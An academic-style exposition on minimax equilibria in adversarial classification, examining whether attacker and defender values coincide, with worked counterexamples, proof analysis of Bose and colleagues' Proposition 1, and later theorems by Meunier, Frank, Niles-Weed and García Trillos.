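A method from Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, confirms the min-max value. It assigns each data point the lowest probability of its correct label that an attacker can force. If two points with different labels have overlapping admissible sets, these probabilities can add up to at most 1, because the attacker can bring both points to the same location. Let m be the probability for the middle point. Each outer point can then have at most 1 − m, so the defender minimises

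−(1/3)·[2·ln(1 − m) + ln m].

The minimum is at m = 1/3, with a value of 0.637. The calculation uses the distance only to determine which admissible sets overlap.

If the attacker cannot randomise, min-max remains 0.637, because noise does not help the attacker against a fixed classifier, but max-min falls to 0.462. This leaves a gap of about 0.174 even though the distance, the loss and the hypothesis class are all convex, so a convex distance is not enough to close the gap when the generator must be deterministic. Bose and colleagues likewise say that one cannot generally expect an equilibrium with a deterministic generator.

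In this example, the gap is in the loss, not the number of errors, because randomising the attack raises only the cross-entropy. The deterministic attack already forces every classifier to misclassify at least a third of the data, since two points with opposite labels share a location. The randomised attack can't force more errors, because the defender can always answer +.

Noise matters here because a third of the probability sits on a single point. Suppose the data labelled − were instead spread evenly between 0.95 and 1.05. A deterministic generator could then send everything below 1 to 0.5 and the rest to 1.5, with the same result as a coin flip. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a theorem that gives a deterministic optimal attack whenever the data have a density and the norm is strictly convex, as L2 is, but they leave the question open for L∞. The theorem does not cover finite datasets, because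 they have no density.

A narrower hypothesis class can also make noise unnecessary. For logistic regression under an L∞ bound, Bose and colleagues find a deterministic optimal generator if none of the optimal classifier's weights is zero. It changes every pixel by exactly ε and moves all images with the same label in the same direction, towards the other class.

### When the defender has to randomise too

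*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines an equilibrium for when neither side randomizes. Meunier and colleagues give an example where no such equilibrium exists.

The points −1 and 1 have label + and probability 1/4 each, while the point 0 has label − and probability 1/2. The attacker can move any point by up to 1, and the loss is the error rate. The defender has only two classifiers. One predicts + only to the left of −0.5, and the other only to the right of 0.5.

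The attacker moves both + points to 0, where both classifiers answer −, which makes half the data wrong whatever the defender does. The − point can go to −1, where it fools the first classifier, or to 1, where it fools the second. No location fools both. The error rate depends on who moves first and who can use a coin flip:

| Who moves first, and how | Error rate after the best response |
|---|---|
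| Attacker, deterministic | 1/2 |
| Attacker, with a coin flip for the − point | 3/4 |
| Defender, with a coin flip between the classifiers | 3/4 |
| Defender, with a single classifier | 1 |

The min-max and max-min values are equal only when both sides randomise. Choosing between the two classifiers at random gives the defender every mixture of them, which serves the same purpose as the convex hypothesis class in Proposition 1. Unlike the three-point example above, this example has a gap in the error rate itself. The gap arises because the small hypothesis class leaves out the classifier that always answers +, which would be wrong on only half the data.

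### The distribution that is hardest to classify

The inner minimum in the max-min problem depends only on the adversarial distribution and the hypothesis class. Bose and colleagues call it the F-entropy of p_g when the loss is cross-entropy:

H_F(p_g) = min over f in F of E[ℓ(f(x'), y)], with (x', y) drawn from p_g.

The attacker's optimum is the admissible distribution with the highest F-entropy, which is the altered dataset on which the best classifier in F does worst. In his blog post, Bose describes the result as an attack on the data distribution itself.

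If F contains every measurable classifier, the best response is to output the true probability of each label given x'. The F-entropy then equals the conditional entropy,

−E[ Σ p_g(y | x')·ln p_g(y | x') ], with the sum over all labels y,

which measures how uncertain the label remains after someone has seen x'. (The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign.)

In the example with the points 0, 1 and 2, two thirds of the labels are + and one third are −. The entropy of these frequencies is 0.637. The randomised attack produces these same proportions at both 0.5 and 1.5, so the altered point carries no information about its label. A larger ε would not help the attacker, because a classifier that outputs p = 2/3 everywhere has an expected loss of 0.637 under any attack.

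Enlarging F never raises the F-entropy, because the minimum is then taken over more classifiers. An attacker who knows less about the target has to allow for a larger class, so the loss they can guarantee is the same or lower. The class also affects which attack is best. The table compares all measurable classifiers with linear ones, whose log-odds for + have the form wx + b.

| Attack on the points 0, 1 and 2 | F-entropy, all measurable classifiers | F-entropy, linear classifiers |
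|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.637 |
| 0 and 1 move to 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 0 moves to 0.5, 2 to 1.5, and 1 to either at random | 0.637 | 0.637 |

A linear classifier cannot separate the original points, because the − point lies between two + points, so its best choice is p = 2/3 everywhere. Moving the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5 is the best deterministic attack when F contains every measurable classifier, but it makes the task easier for a linear one, which can then set p = 1/2 at 0.5 and bring p as close to 1 as desired at 2. An attacker who knows that the target is linear should therefore not move these points.

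Bose and colleagues show a similar dependence on the class of classifiers, using two crescent-shaped groups of points. The best attack shifts each group as a whole against linear classifiers, but pushes the corners of the crescents closer together against classifiers with polynomial features.

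## How does the proof work, and where does it use convexity of the distance?

Bose and colleagues prove Proposition 1 by rewriting the game so that a general theorem about two-player games applies. Ky Fan published that theorem in *Minimax Theorems* in 1953. The distance matters only because it determines which distributions the attacker can produce. Fan's theorem requires this set of distributions to be convex, and Bose and colleagues cite the convexity of the distance to show that it is. But the set is convex for any distance if the generator has enough noise. The proof has a gap elsewhere, because they quote a continuity condition without checking that it holds.

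### Fan's theorem

Let U be the options of the player who maximises the payoff ψ(u, v), and V the options of the player who minimises it. Fan's theorem says that

inf over v of [ max over u of ψ(u, v) ] = max over u of [ inf over v of ψ(u, v) ]

under three conditions:

- U is convex and compact, and V is convex.
- ψ is concave in u and convex in v.
- ψ is upper semicontinuous in u for every fixed v.

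A function is concave if its negative is convex, so a linear function is both concave and convex. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. Upper semicontinuity means that when options u₁, u₂, … converge to u, the payoff at u is at least the limit of their payoffs. The theorem uses "inf", the greatest lower bound, instead of Proposition 1's "min" because there may be no best v.

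Bose and colleagues quote the theorem with the compact set on the minimising side. In their game the attacker maximises over the compact set, so the two roles have to be swapped. Meunier and colleagues state the swapped version given above.

Fan's proof starts with any number α above the max-min value, so no attack guarantees a loss of α. For every attack, some classifier therefore keeps the loss below α. By upper semicontinuity, the same classifier also keeps the loss below α for all sufficiently similar attacks. Because the set of attacks is compact, finitely many of these classifiers cover every attack. Fan then uses convexity on both sides to combine them, two at a time, into a single classifier that keeps the loss below α for every attack. The min-max value is therefore at most α. Since α can be arbitrarily close to the max-min value, min-max cannot exceed max-min, and weak duality gives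 the reverse inequality.

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, for games in which each player chooses at random from a finite list. Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, credits Fan with first extending such theorems beyond convex subsets of vector spaces. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, weakened the condition on the payoff from convex to quasiconvex, but required the payoff to be semicontinuous in each player's choice.

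| Theorem | What the players choose from | Payoff | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1928 | random choices from two finite lists | linear for each player | automatic |
| Fan, 1953 | one compact set and one arbitrary set | concave for one player, convex for the other | semicontinuous on the compact side |
| Sion, 1958 | two convex sets, at least one of them compact | quasiconcave for one player, quasiconvex for the other | semicontinuous on both sides |

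Fan's theorem suits the attack game because it requires no notion of convergence for classifiers. Sion's weaker condition on the payoff would not help, since the payoff already satisfies Fan's stronger one. Quasiconvexity in Sion's theorem describes how the payoff depends on the players' choices and is unrelated to the distance between images.

### From generators to distributions

The payoff depends on a generator g only through its adversarial distribution p_g. Bose and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose a distribution from

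Δ = { p_g : g is a generator that keeps within the bound }.

Δ contains exactly the distributions that permitted generators produce, so the change affects neither the min-max value nor the max-min value.

It does make the payoff linear for the attacker. If p and q are two distributions and t is between 0 and 1, then

φ(f, tp + (1 − t)q) = t·φ(f, p) + (1 − t)·φ(f, q),

because an expected value under a mixture is the weighted average of the two expected values. The extra term for unaltered reference data doesn't depend on the attack, so it adds the same amount to both sides.

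Suppose the data consist of the single point 0 with label +, the distance is |x' − x|, and ε is 1. Generator g₁ always returns −1 and generator g₂ always returns 1. Suppose also that a classifier has a loss of 2 at −1, 1 at 1, and 0.1 at 0. An attacker who uses the two generators equally often causes an expected loss of 1.5, the average of 2 and 1. An attacker who averages the generators' outputs always returns 0 and causes a loss of 0.1. The payoff is linear in the attacker's distribution over generators but not in a generator's output.

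For the defender, the payoff has to be convex in f. It is, because the loss is convex in the classifier's output by assumption, and taking an expected value preserves convexity. Averaging two classifiers here means averaging their outputs, not their weights. For example, a tiny network with weights a and b might compute the log-odds of the label + as a·b·x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give log-odds of x, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.31 at x = 1 when the label is +. Averaging the two outputs gives x again, with the same loss, but averaging the weights gives (0, 0), which outputs 0 for every x and has a loss of 0.69. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights.

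### The coin flip

To show that Δ is convex, Bose and colleagues take two permitted generators g₁ and g₂ and a weight t. They need a third permitted generator whose distribution is t·p_g₁ + (1 − t)·p_g₂, and they construct

g₃(x, y, z) = δ(z)·g₁(x, y, z) + (1 − δ(z))·g₂(x, y, z),

where δ(z) is a coin flip that gives 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. They then say that g₃ keeps within the bound "by convexity" of the distance.

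The bound d(g₃(x, y, z), x) ≤ ε does not require d to be convex. This point does not appear in the paper or its reviews, but it follows from the definition of δ. Since δ(z) is always 0 or 1, g₃ never mixes the two images, even though its formula looks like a weighted average. It returns exactly the output of g₁ when δ(z) = 1 and of g₂ when δ(z) = 0. Both outputs are within ε of x by assumption, so the bound holds for any function d.

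The proof also works for L0 distance. If the attacker may change only one value of the image (0, 0), and g₁ returns (1, 0) while g₂ returns (0, 1), then g₃ returns one of these two images. It never returns their average, which is forbidden because it changes both values.

The coin flip in the proof works without convexity of the distance. Convexity would matter if the new generator instead returned the average t·g₁ + (1 − t)·g₂, because a convex distance, or just convex admissible sets, would keep this average within ε. But this generator has the wrong distribution. With outputs of −1 and 1 and t = 1/2, it always returns 0, whereas the proof needs a generator that returns −1 half the time and 1 half the time.

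An earlier version of the paper fits this reading. It uses the same coin flip, and its appendix states Proposition 1 with no condition on the distance.

### The case of finitely many images

Bose and colleagues begin with a simpler case in which there are only finitely many possible images, as when each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A generator is then a table of probabilities P_g(x' | x, y), which give the chance that it turns x with label y into x'. The adversarial distribution is

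P_adv(x', y) = Σ P_data(x, y)·P_g(x' | x, y), with the sum over all originals x,

and the bound requires P_g(x' | x, y) = 0 whenever x' is more than ε away from x.

Mixing two such tables keeps every required zero, because a weighted average of zeros is zero. Suppose the image is a single pixel at level 100 that may change by at most one level. One generator always returns 99, and another returns 100 or 101 with equal probability. An equal mixture of the two returns 99 with probability 1/2 and 100 and 101 with probability 1/4 each, and it never returns any other level.

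Since P_adv depends linearly on the table, the set of adversarial distributions is convex. It is also compact, because it is closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space. Bose and colleagues use no property of the distance in this argument. A convex distance would not make sense for whole-number pixel values, which are the case closest to practice.

### How much noise the generator needs

For g₃ to have the right distribution, the coin flip must be independent of whatever noise the generators g₁ and g₂ use. Bose and colleagues don't state this assumption, but it is necessary because g₁ and g₂ may already use the noise z, and δ is a function of the same z.

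Suppose z is a single fair coin flip, and again the only data point is 0 and ε is 1. Let g₁ return −1 for heads and 1 for tails, and let g₂ always return 0. An equal mixture of their distributions puts probability 1/4 on −1, 1/4 on 1, and 1/2 on 0. No generator can produce this mixture from one coin flip, because each of a generator's outputs has probability 1/2 or 1, so Δ isn't convex here even though the distance is.

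A random number z spread evenly between 0 and 1 solves the problem. Its decimal digits in odd positions form one number u, and those in even positions form another number z'. For example, 0.3719… splits into 0.31… and 0.79…. The two numbers are independent, and each is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker can use u for the coin and z' as the noise for the chosen generator:

g₃(x, y, z) = g₁(x, y, z') if u < t, and g₂(x, y, z') otherwise.

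Bose and colleagues assume that the generator can produce any random output within the bound, which amounts to assuming noise of this kind. Meunier and colleagues avoid the issue by describing an attack as a joint distribution of original and altered images. A mixture of two such distributions is also a joint distribution, and it satisfies the bound because both of its parts do.

### What the reviewers doubted

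Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Bose and colleagues' paper doubted Proposition 1. One wrote that the payoff isn't convex-concave when the classifier is a deep nonlinear network. The other wrote that the proposition "seems to be false" because the payoff itself has to be convex, not just the set of options. A third reviewer thought the proof looked sound.

Bose and colleagues replied that the payoff is convex in f because the loss is, and linear in p_g because it is an expected value. The first reviewer accepted that the payoff is convex-concave in f and p_g, but objected that Proposition 1 is about g, and that the map from g to p_g is not linear. The other sceptical reviewer asked why Bose and colleagues had treated g and p_g as the same thing, and neither reviewer changed their mind.

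The reviewers were right that the map isn't linear, as the outputs −1 and 1 show. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because the min-max and max-min values are the same whether the attacker chooses a generator or a distribution from Δ.

Fan's own definitions lead to the same conclusion. Fan calls a payoff concave on a set of options if, for any two options and any weights, some third option's payoff against every opponent is at least the weighted average of the two options' payoffs. The set doesn't have to allow addition or averaging. The coin-flip generator g₃ is such an option, since its payoff against every classifier is exactly the weighted average. So the payoff is concave in Fan's sense on the set of generators itself.

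The conference accepted the paper. The meta-review of Bose and colleagues doesn't mention the dispute and says that the paper proves an equilibrium. None of the reviews discusses convexity of the distance or semicontinuity.

### Compactness

Fan's theorem also requires Δ to be compact, which depends on a notion of convergence for distributions. Bose and colleagues use weak convergence, under which distributions converge if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges. For example, as n grows, an attack that always returns 1/n converges to one that always returns 0.

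For infinitely many possible images, they argue in one sentence that Skorokhod's representation theorem shows Δ to be closed, and that Δ is therefore compact as a closed subset of a compact set. They don't name the compact set. The natural candidate is the set of all distributions of labelled images, which is compact if the input space is. This holds when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but not when the input space is unbounded, because an attack that always returns n has no limit as n grows.

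Skorokhod's theorem turns weakly converging distributions into random variables that converge with probability 1. We can fill in the argument by applying the theorem to a sequence of pairs of original and altered images, (Xₙ, X'ₙ), which converge to a pair (X, X'). Every pair in the sequence satisfies d(X'ₙ, Xₙ) ≤ ε, so the limit satisfies the same bound, provided that the set of pairs within distance ε is closed. With enough noise, some generator produces this limit.

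Closedness is a much weaker requirement than convexity. The square-root distance isn't convex, but it is continuous, so its bound is closed. The L0 bound is also closed, because a limit of changes to at most k values is a change to at most k values. A strict bound, d(x', x) < ε, would not be closed. With ε = 0.1, for example, changes of 0.09, 0.099, 0.0999 and so on all satisfy the bound, but their limit, 0.1, does not.

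Convexity could have helped here, though Bose and colleagues do not make the argument. A convex function with finite values on all of n-dimensional space is continuous, so a convex distance of this kind has closed admissible sets. Any other continuous distance also has closed admissible sets.

Meunier and colleagues prove compactness in full, and their proof also covers unbounded input spaces. They first choose a compact set K that contains all but a small fraction of the data. They assume a metric whose closed balls are compact, so the points within ε of K also form a compact set. Every attack keeps all but the same small fraction of the data inside this larger set. Prokhorov's theorem then guarantees that every sequence of attacks has a convergent subsequence. An argument about pairs like the one above shows that the limit is a permitted attack. The proof needs the distance to be a metric,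 but doesn't need it to be convex.

### The condition that the proof does not check

Fan's theorem also requires the payoff to be upper semicontinuous in the attacker's distribution for every classifier in F. Bose and colleagues state this condition when they quote the theorem, but they don't show that their payoff satisfies it, and it can fail for arbitrary measurable classifiers.

Sion shows how much this can matter with a game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser chooses a number below 1/2 and the minimiser chooses 0, or if the maximiser chooses 1/2 or more and the minimiser chooses 1. Otherwise it is 1. Whoever moves second can always get the payoff they want, which is 0 for the minimiser and 1 for the maximiser. Fan's theorem would not apply to this game anyway, because the payoff is only quasiconcave and quasiconvex.

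The same thing can happen with a payoff that is linear for the attacker and convex for the defender, and it contradicts Proposition 1 as stated. Let the data consist of one single-pixel image with value 0 and label +. The distance is |x' − x| and ε is 0.5, so the attacker can choose any value from 0 to 0.5. For n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, let fₙ be the classifier that gives + a probability of

- 1/2 if the pixel value is strictly between 0 and 1/n, and
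- 1 everywhere else, including at 0.

Let F contain these classifiers and all weighted averages of finitely many of them. All four conditions of Proposition 1 hold: cross-entropy is convex, the distance is convex, the attacker may use any measurable generator within the bound, and F is convex.

If the defender moves first, they choose an average of finitely many fₙ. Let N be the largest n among them. At any pixel value strictly between 0 and 1/N, each of these classifiers assigns probability 1/2 to +, so their average does too. The attacker moves the pixel there and causes a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. No classifier in F has a higher loss, so the min-max value is 0.693.

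If the attacker moves first, the defender can respond with fₙ for a large n. The expected loss is 0.693 times the probability that the altered pixel lies strictly between 0 and 1/n. No pixel value lies in all of these intervals, so this probability falls towards 0 as n grows, whatever distribution the attacker chose. The max-min value, with "inf" in place of "min", is therefore 0.

The gap arises because the payoff drops at the limit of a sequence of attacks. Attacks that always return 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on converge to an attack that leaves the pixel at 0. Against any fₙ, they eventually cause a loss of 0.693, but their limit causes none. As a result, the step in Fan's argument from infinitely many classifiers to finitely many fails. Every attack has an fₙ that keeps its loss below 0.5, but no finite set of these classifiers includes one for every attack.

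This class is artificial, and many ordinary classes don't have the problem. If the input space is compact and every classifier in F is continuous with finite losses, each classifier's loss is a bounded continuous function of the image, so the payoff is continuous by the definition of weak convergence. Linear classifiers with fixed continuous features, one of the two main cases Bose and colleagues name, satisfy this condition.

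Meunier and colleagues explicitly assume that the loss is bounded and, for each classifier, upper semicontinuous in the input. They prove that the payoff is then upper semicontinuous in the attacker's distribution. Their assumption allows even the error count for two labels, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, because they count a score of exactly zero as an error. The limit of a sequence of misclassified inputs is therefore also misclassified.

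With finitely many images, the payoff is a finite sum and therefore continuous, as long as every loss is finite. But cross-entropy is infinite when a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0. If F contains the classifier that gives every label the same probability, the defender can mix 1% of it into any other classifier. This raises the loss by at most 0.01 and, with ten labels, caps it at 6.9. The defender can make the added share arbitrarily small, so the min-max and max-min values are still equal.

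The other main case is the class of all measurable classifiers. Semicontinuity fails for many of them, so Fan's theorem doesn't cover this class directly when there are infinitely many possible images. The min-max and max-min values can still be equal, but showing this requires a different proof. Frank and Niles-Weed give one for two labels and norm-bounded perturbations.

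## Does the switching result fail when the distance is not convex?

No, the min-max and max-min values can be equal even when the distance is far from convex. The example with three data points shows this with little calculation, and several theorems prove equality without assuming that the distance is convex.

### Three permitted moves

The data are again 0 with label +, 1 with label − and 2 with label +, each with probability 1/3. Previously the attacker could move each point anywhere within 0.6. Now there are only three options: leave the point where it is, move it exactly 0.5 to the left, or move it exactly 0.5 to the right. With ε = 0.5, the following distance permits these moves and no others:

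- d(x', x) = 0 if x' and x are the same point
- d(x', x) = 0.5 if they are exactly 0.5 apart
- d(x', x) = 1 otherwise

This distance is a metric. It is symmetric and is zero only for identical points. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). If y differs from both x and z, each term on the right is at least 0.5, so their sum is at least 1, and no distance is larger than 1. If y equals x or z, one term on the right is zero and the other equals the left side.

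The admissible set of the middle point is {0.5, 1, 1.5}. This set isn't convex because it contains 0.5 and 1 but not 0.75, which is at distance 1 from the original. As with L0, no convex distance could produce this set.

The best randomised attack from the original example needs only these three moves. It sends 0 to 0.5, 2 to 1.5, and the middle point to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Max-min is therefore still at least 0.637. A defender who outputs p = 2/3 everywhere has an expected loss of 0.637 under any attack, because the attacker can't change how common the labels are. Min-max is therefore at most 0.637, and since max-min never exceeds min-max, both equal 0.637.

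A deterministic generator can still merge the middle point with only one neighbour, which gives 0.462. Deterministic generators have the same gap under both distances, and noise closes it in both cases.

The two values can agree even when the attack doesn't remove all information about the labels. In the three-point example it does remove all of it, so 0.637 is a ceiling for both values. If we add a fourth point at 10 with label − and give each point probability 1/4, the ceiling rises to ln 2, or 0.693, but the attacker can't bring the new point near the others. A classifier with p = 2/3 to the left of 5 and p = 0 to the right keeps the expected loss at 3/4 × 0.637 = 0.477. The same attack on the first three points forces at least that much loss, so the two values are again equal, well below the ceiling.

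### A theorem for metrics with compact balls

Meunier and colleagues prove equality in general, under three assumptions:

- The inputs lie in a metric space whose closed balls are compact. (The space must also be complete and separable, two technical conditions that hold for images under any norm.)
- The loss lies between 0 and some fixed number M and, for each classifier, is upper semicontinuous in the input.
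- Both sides may randomise. The defender draws a classifier from a probability distribution over the available ones, and the attacker may move each input at random within its admissible set.

They describe the attacker's options through couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has those two as its marginals. For the randomised attack on the three points, the coupling of original and altered data is a small table:

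| Original point | Probability of moving to 0.5 | Probability of moving to 1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, label + | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, label − | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2, label + | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The row totals are the original data distribution, and the column totals are the altered one. A coupling satisfies the bound if, with probability 1, the original and altered inputs are within ε of each other and have the same label. The set of adversarial distributions contains every distribution that has such a coupling with the data distribution.

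Proposition 1 of Meunier and colleagues states that this set is convex and compact for any ε and any metric of the kind described. The set is convex because averaging two such tables mixes probabilities rather than positions, which is also why the coin flip of Bose and colleagues works. It is compact because the balls are compact.

Meunier and colleagues obtain the same set from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. They set the cost of a move to zero if the bound permits it and to infinity otherwise. The total cost of a coupling is then either zero or infinite, so any finite budget gives the attacker the same options.

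Their Theorem 1 is the switching result:

inf over μ of [ max over Q of E[ℓ] ] = max over Q of [ inf over μ of E[ℓ] ],

where μ is the defender's distribution over classifiers and Q is the adversarial distribution. The expected loss is linear in each, so Fan's theorem applies. A best defence exists if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in those parameters.

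The motivating example, in which a coin flip between two classifiers lowers the worst-case error rate from 1 to 3/4, also works without convexity. Every attack in it either moves a point a distance of exactly 1 or leaves it in place. If those were the only moves available, all the error rates would stay the same.

Randomising helped less in Meunier and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. They trained mixtures of up to four networks against L∞ attacks at 8/255 and report that the mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than 1%. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one. They caution that it is hard to draw precise conclusions from experiments that need this much computation.

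### Without a randomised defender

In Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues, the defender cannot choose a classifier at random. Theorem 3 in the appendix of Meunier and colleagues is a closer counterpart to that result. If the set of classifiers is convex and the loss is convex in the classifier, the min-max and max-min values are equal even when the defender must commit to a single classifier. The attacker may still randomise, and the distance need not be convex.

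The two results differ mainly in their conditions on the loss. Theorem 3 requires it to be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Upper semicontinuity excludes the counterexample in which each classifier's loss dropped from 0.693 to 0 at a single pixel value. Requiring a bounded loss also excludes cross-entropy, unless the classifiers keep every probability above some positive minimum.

The requirement that balls be compact also excludes some distances, but not for lack of convexity. Under L0, two different images are always at least 1 apart, so a sequence of different images never converges. With real pixel values, an L0 ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many images and therefore isn't compact. The three-move metric has the same problem on the whole line. Both metrics meet the requirement when the set of inputs is finite, because every finite set is compact. Stored images are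 a finite set, as are the seven points that the three-move attacker can reach, from −0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

### Infinity-Wasserstein balls

Much of the later work writes the distance bound as a condition on distributions. A coupling between two distributions P and Q moves probability mass from P to Q. The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞(P, Q) is the smallest value, over all couplings, of the largest distance that any mass moves. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P contains every Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε.

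The Wasserstein distance used for image similarity measures how far brightness must move between pixels, whereas W∞ here measures how far probability must move between whole images. An ordinary Wasserstein distance between datasets would average over all moves. W∞ takes the largest, so only W∞ matches an attacker who must keep every image within ε. Suppose a dataset has 100 equally likely images, all far apart, and an attacker moves one of them by 0.5. The average distance is 0.005, but W∞ is 0.5.

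With two labels, the attacker chooses one distribution from the ball around the + data and another from the ball around the − data, so labels cannot change. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, for a fixed classifier, the highest expected loss over these balls equals the expected loss when the attacker moves each input separately to its worst allowed position. Minimizing over classifiers therefore gives the same value in both descriptions.

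### Two labels and every measurable classifier

Frank and Niles-Weed prove equality for the class of all measurable classifiers, a case Fan's theorem doesn't cover directly, when there are two labels and perturbations are bounded in a norm. A classifier gives each input a score f(x) and answers + if the score is positive. The loss is φ(f(x)) for an input labelled + and φ(−f(x)) for one labelled −, where φ is non-negative, never increases, is lower semicontinuous and tends to 0 as its argument grows. An example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−f)), which is cross-entropy written in terms of scores. The defender may use any measurable score function but doesn't randomise.

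Frank and Niles-Weed don't need φ to be convex. In place of the score function, they work with two functions, h₁(x) and h₀(x), which stand for the loss at x under each label. They require only that

η·h₁(x) + (1 − η)·h₀(x) ≥ C*(η) for every η from 0 to 1,

where C*(η) is the lowest expected loss of any single score when the label is + with probability η. Every real score function gives a pair that satisfies this condition, but so do some pairs that no score function produces.

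The worst-case loss is a convex function of the pair, whatever the shape of φ. Frank and Niles-Weed first restrict the pairs to continuous functions on a bounded region, which avoids the problem with semicontinuity. They then apply the Fenchel-Rockafellar theorem, which turns a convex minimisation into a concave maximisation of equal value. This maximisation is the attacker's problem over the two ∞-Wasserstein balls. Finally, they extend the result to measurable functions and unbounded data, and show that the additional pairs do not lower the minimum.

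The last step is surprising when φ isn't convex. Take the margin loss, which is 1 for scores up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at a score of 1, and is 0 from there on. A score of 1 has a loss of 0 if the label is + and 1 if it is −, and a score of −1 has the reverse. A score of 0 has a loss of 1 under either label. A coin flip between 1 and −1 has an expected loss of 0.5 under each label, which no fixed score can match. This pair of expected losses is among the additional pairs, but a defender who can choose any measurable score function doesn't need it. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, a coin flip helps because the defender has only two classifiers to choose from.

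Pydi and Jog proved the first theorem of this kind in 2021, for the error rate when the data has a density. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) removed the density requirement, so the result also holds for a finite collection of images.

Norms are always convex, so these theorems alone do not cover non-convex distances. But they show that a payoff can violate Fan's continuity condition without creating a gap.

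### From loss to errors

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) uses the switching result to determine how close a classifier's worst-case error rate is to its minimum when its worst-case loss is close to the minimum. This matters in practice because training minimises a loss such as cross-entropy, but the defender cares about errors.

A classifier's worst-case error rate is hard to analyse because every classifier has its own worst attack. The switching result supplies one fixed attack, the optimal adversarial distribution, under which the best classifier's ordinary error rate equals the min-max value. The excess error of any classifier f then splits into two non-negative parts for each label:

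- the additional harm that the worst attack on f does compared with the fixed attack
- the additional errors that f makes under the fixed attack compared with the best classifier

The excess loss splits in the same way, so Frank can compare the two sums part by part. Suppose that, under the optimal attack, the probability of + at every location differs from 1/2 by at least α. Then

excess error ≤ (3 + √5)/2 × excess loss / (φ(0) − C*(1/2 − α)),

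provided the denominator is positive.

In the three-point example with distance |x' − x| and ε = 0.6, the optimal attack makes the probability of + equal to 2/3 at both locations, so α = 1/6. For the logistic loss, φ(0) is 0.693 and C*(1/3) is 0.637, so the bound on the excess error is about 46 times the excess loss. A classifier whose worst-case loss is 0.001 above the minimum therefore has a worst-case error rate at most 4.6 percentage points above the minimum of 1/3.

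Frank also shows that an attack that is optimal for the loss is optimal for the error rate too. The converse is false, since merging 0 and 1 at 0.5 is optimal for the error rate but not for the loss.

For convex losses, the bound becomes useless as α approaches 0, and an example from the 2023 paper by Frank and Niles-Weed shows why. Both labels are equally likely and spread evenly over the same ball, and ε is large enough for the attacker to move any point to any other. A score of 0 everywhere has a logistic loss of 0.693 and an error rate of 1/2, and no classifier does better. If the score is instead 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else, the attacker can move every − point to the centre and every + point away from it. The error rate is then 1, although the worst-case loss is only 0.698.

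Every convex loss has this defect for some data. Meunier and colleagues say this is why their Theorem 3, which requires a convex loss, has limited impact on classification. Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues has the same limitation, since an equilibrium under cross-entropy need not be an equilibrium under classification error.

### More than two labels

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) proves equality for any number of labels. The defender may use any measurable classifier that outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label.

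Their assumptions cover many more distances than those of Meunier and colleagues, because they separate the attacker's bound from the metric that defines convergence. The metric can be the ordinary L2 distance, while a cost function c(x, x') determines which changes are permitted. For a distance bound, c is 0 when x' is within ε of x and infinite otherwise. The cost must be zero for an unchanged image and lower semicontinuous, which here means that the set of permitted pairs (x, x') is closed. They also require a compactness condition, which holds automatically when every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

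The cost doesn't have to be convex or symmetric, or satisfy the triangle inequality. An L0 bound on real pixel values qualifies because it is closed. Bounds on SSIM and on distances between continuous network features also qualify.

García Trillos and colleagues also simplify the attacker's problem. A classifier is most accurate when it chooses the most probable label at each location. Let λ be the smallest distribution of mass that is, at every location, at least as large as the mass of altered data with each label. The total mass of λ is the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach, and the attacker tries to minimise it. Without an attack, λ has to cover the points 0, 1 and 2 separately, so its total mass is 1 and the lowest error rate is 0. Under the randomised attack, λ has mass 1/3 at 0.5, which covers both the 1/3 with label + and the 1/6 with label −, and another 1/3 at 1.5.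 The highest accuracy is therefore 2/3 and the lowest error rate is 1/3.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the approach to convex losses, including cross-entropy. The loss may be infinite for some outputs, as long as at least one output has a finite loss for every label. Cross-entropy meets this condition because its loss is finite for every label when all labels have equal probability, so there is no need to set a minimum for the defender's probabilities.

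Their formula for the min-max value contains a mass λ again, but the attacker now maximises. At a location where label i has probability aᵢ and λ has mass m, the contribution for cross-entropy is

−m + Σ aᵢ − Σ aᵢ·ln(aᵢ/m).

The best m is the total probability at that location, Σ aᵢ. The first two terms then cancel, and the remaining term is the location's share of the conditional entropy. Min-max is therefore the highest conditional entropy that any admissible attack can produce. Bose and colleagues had identified this quantity as the attacker's optimum when the defender can use every measurable classifier. The 2025 result thus confirms their equality in that case for any number of labels, and does not require the distance to be convex.

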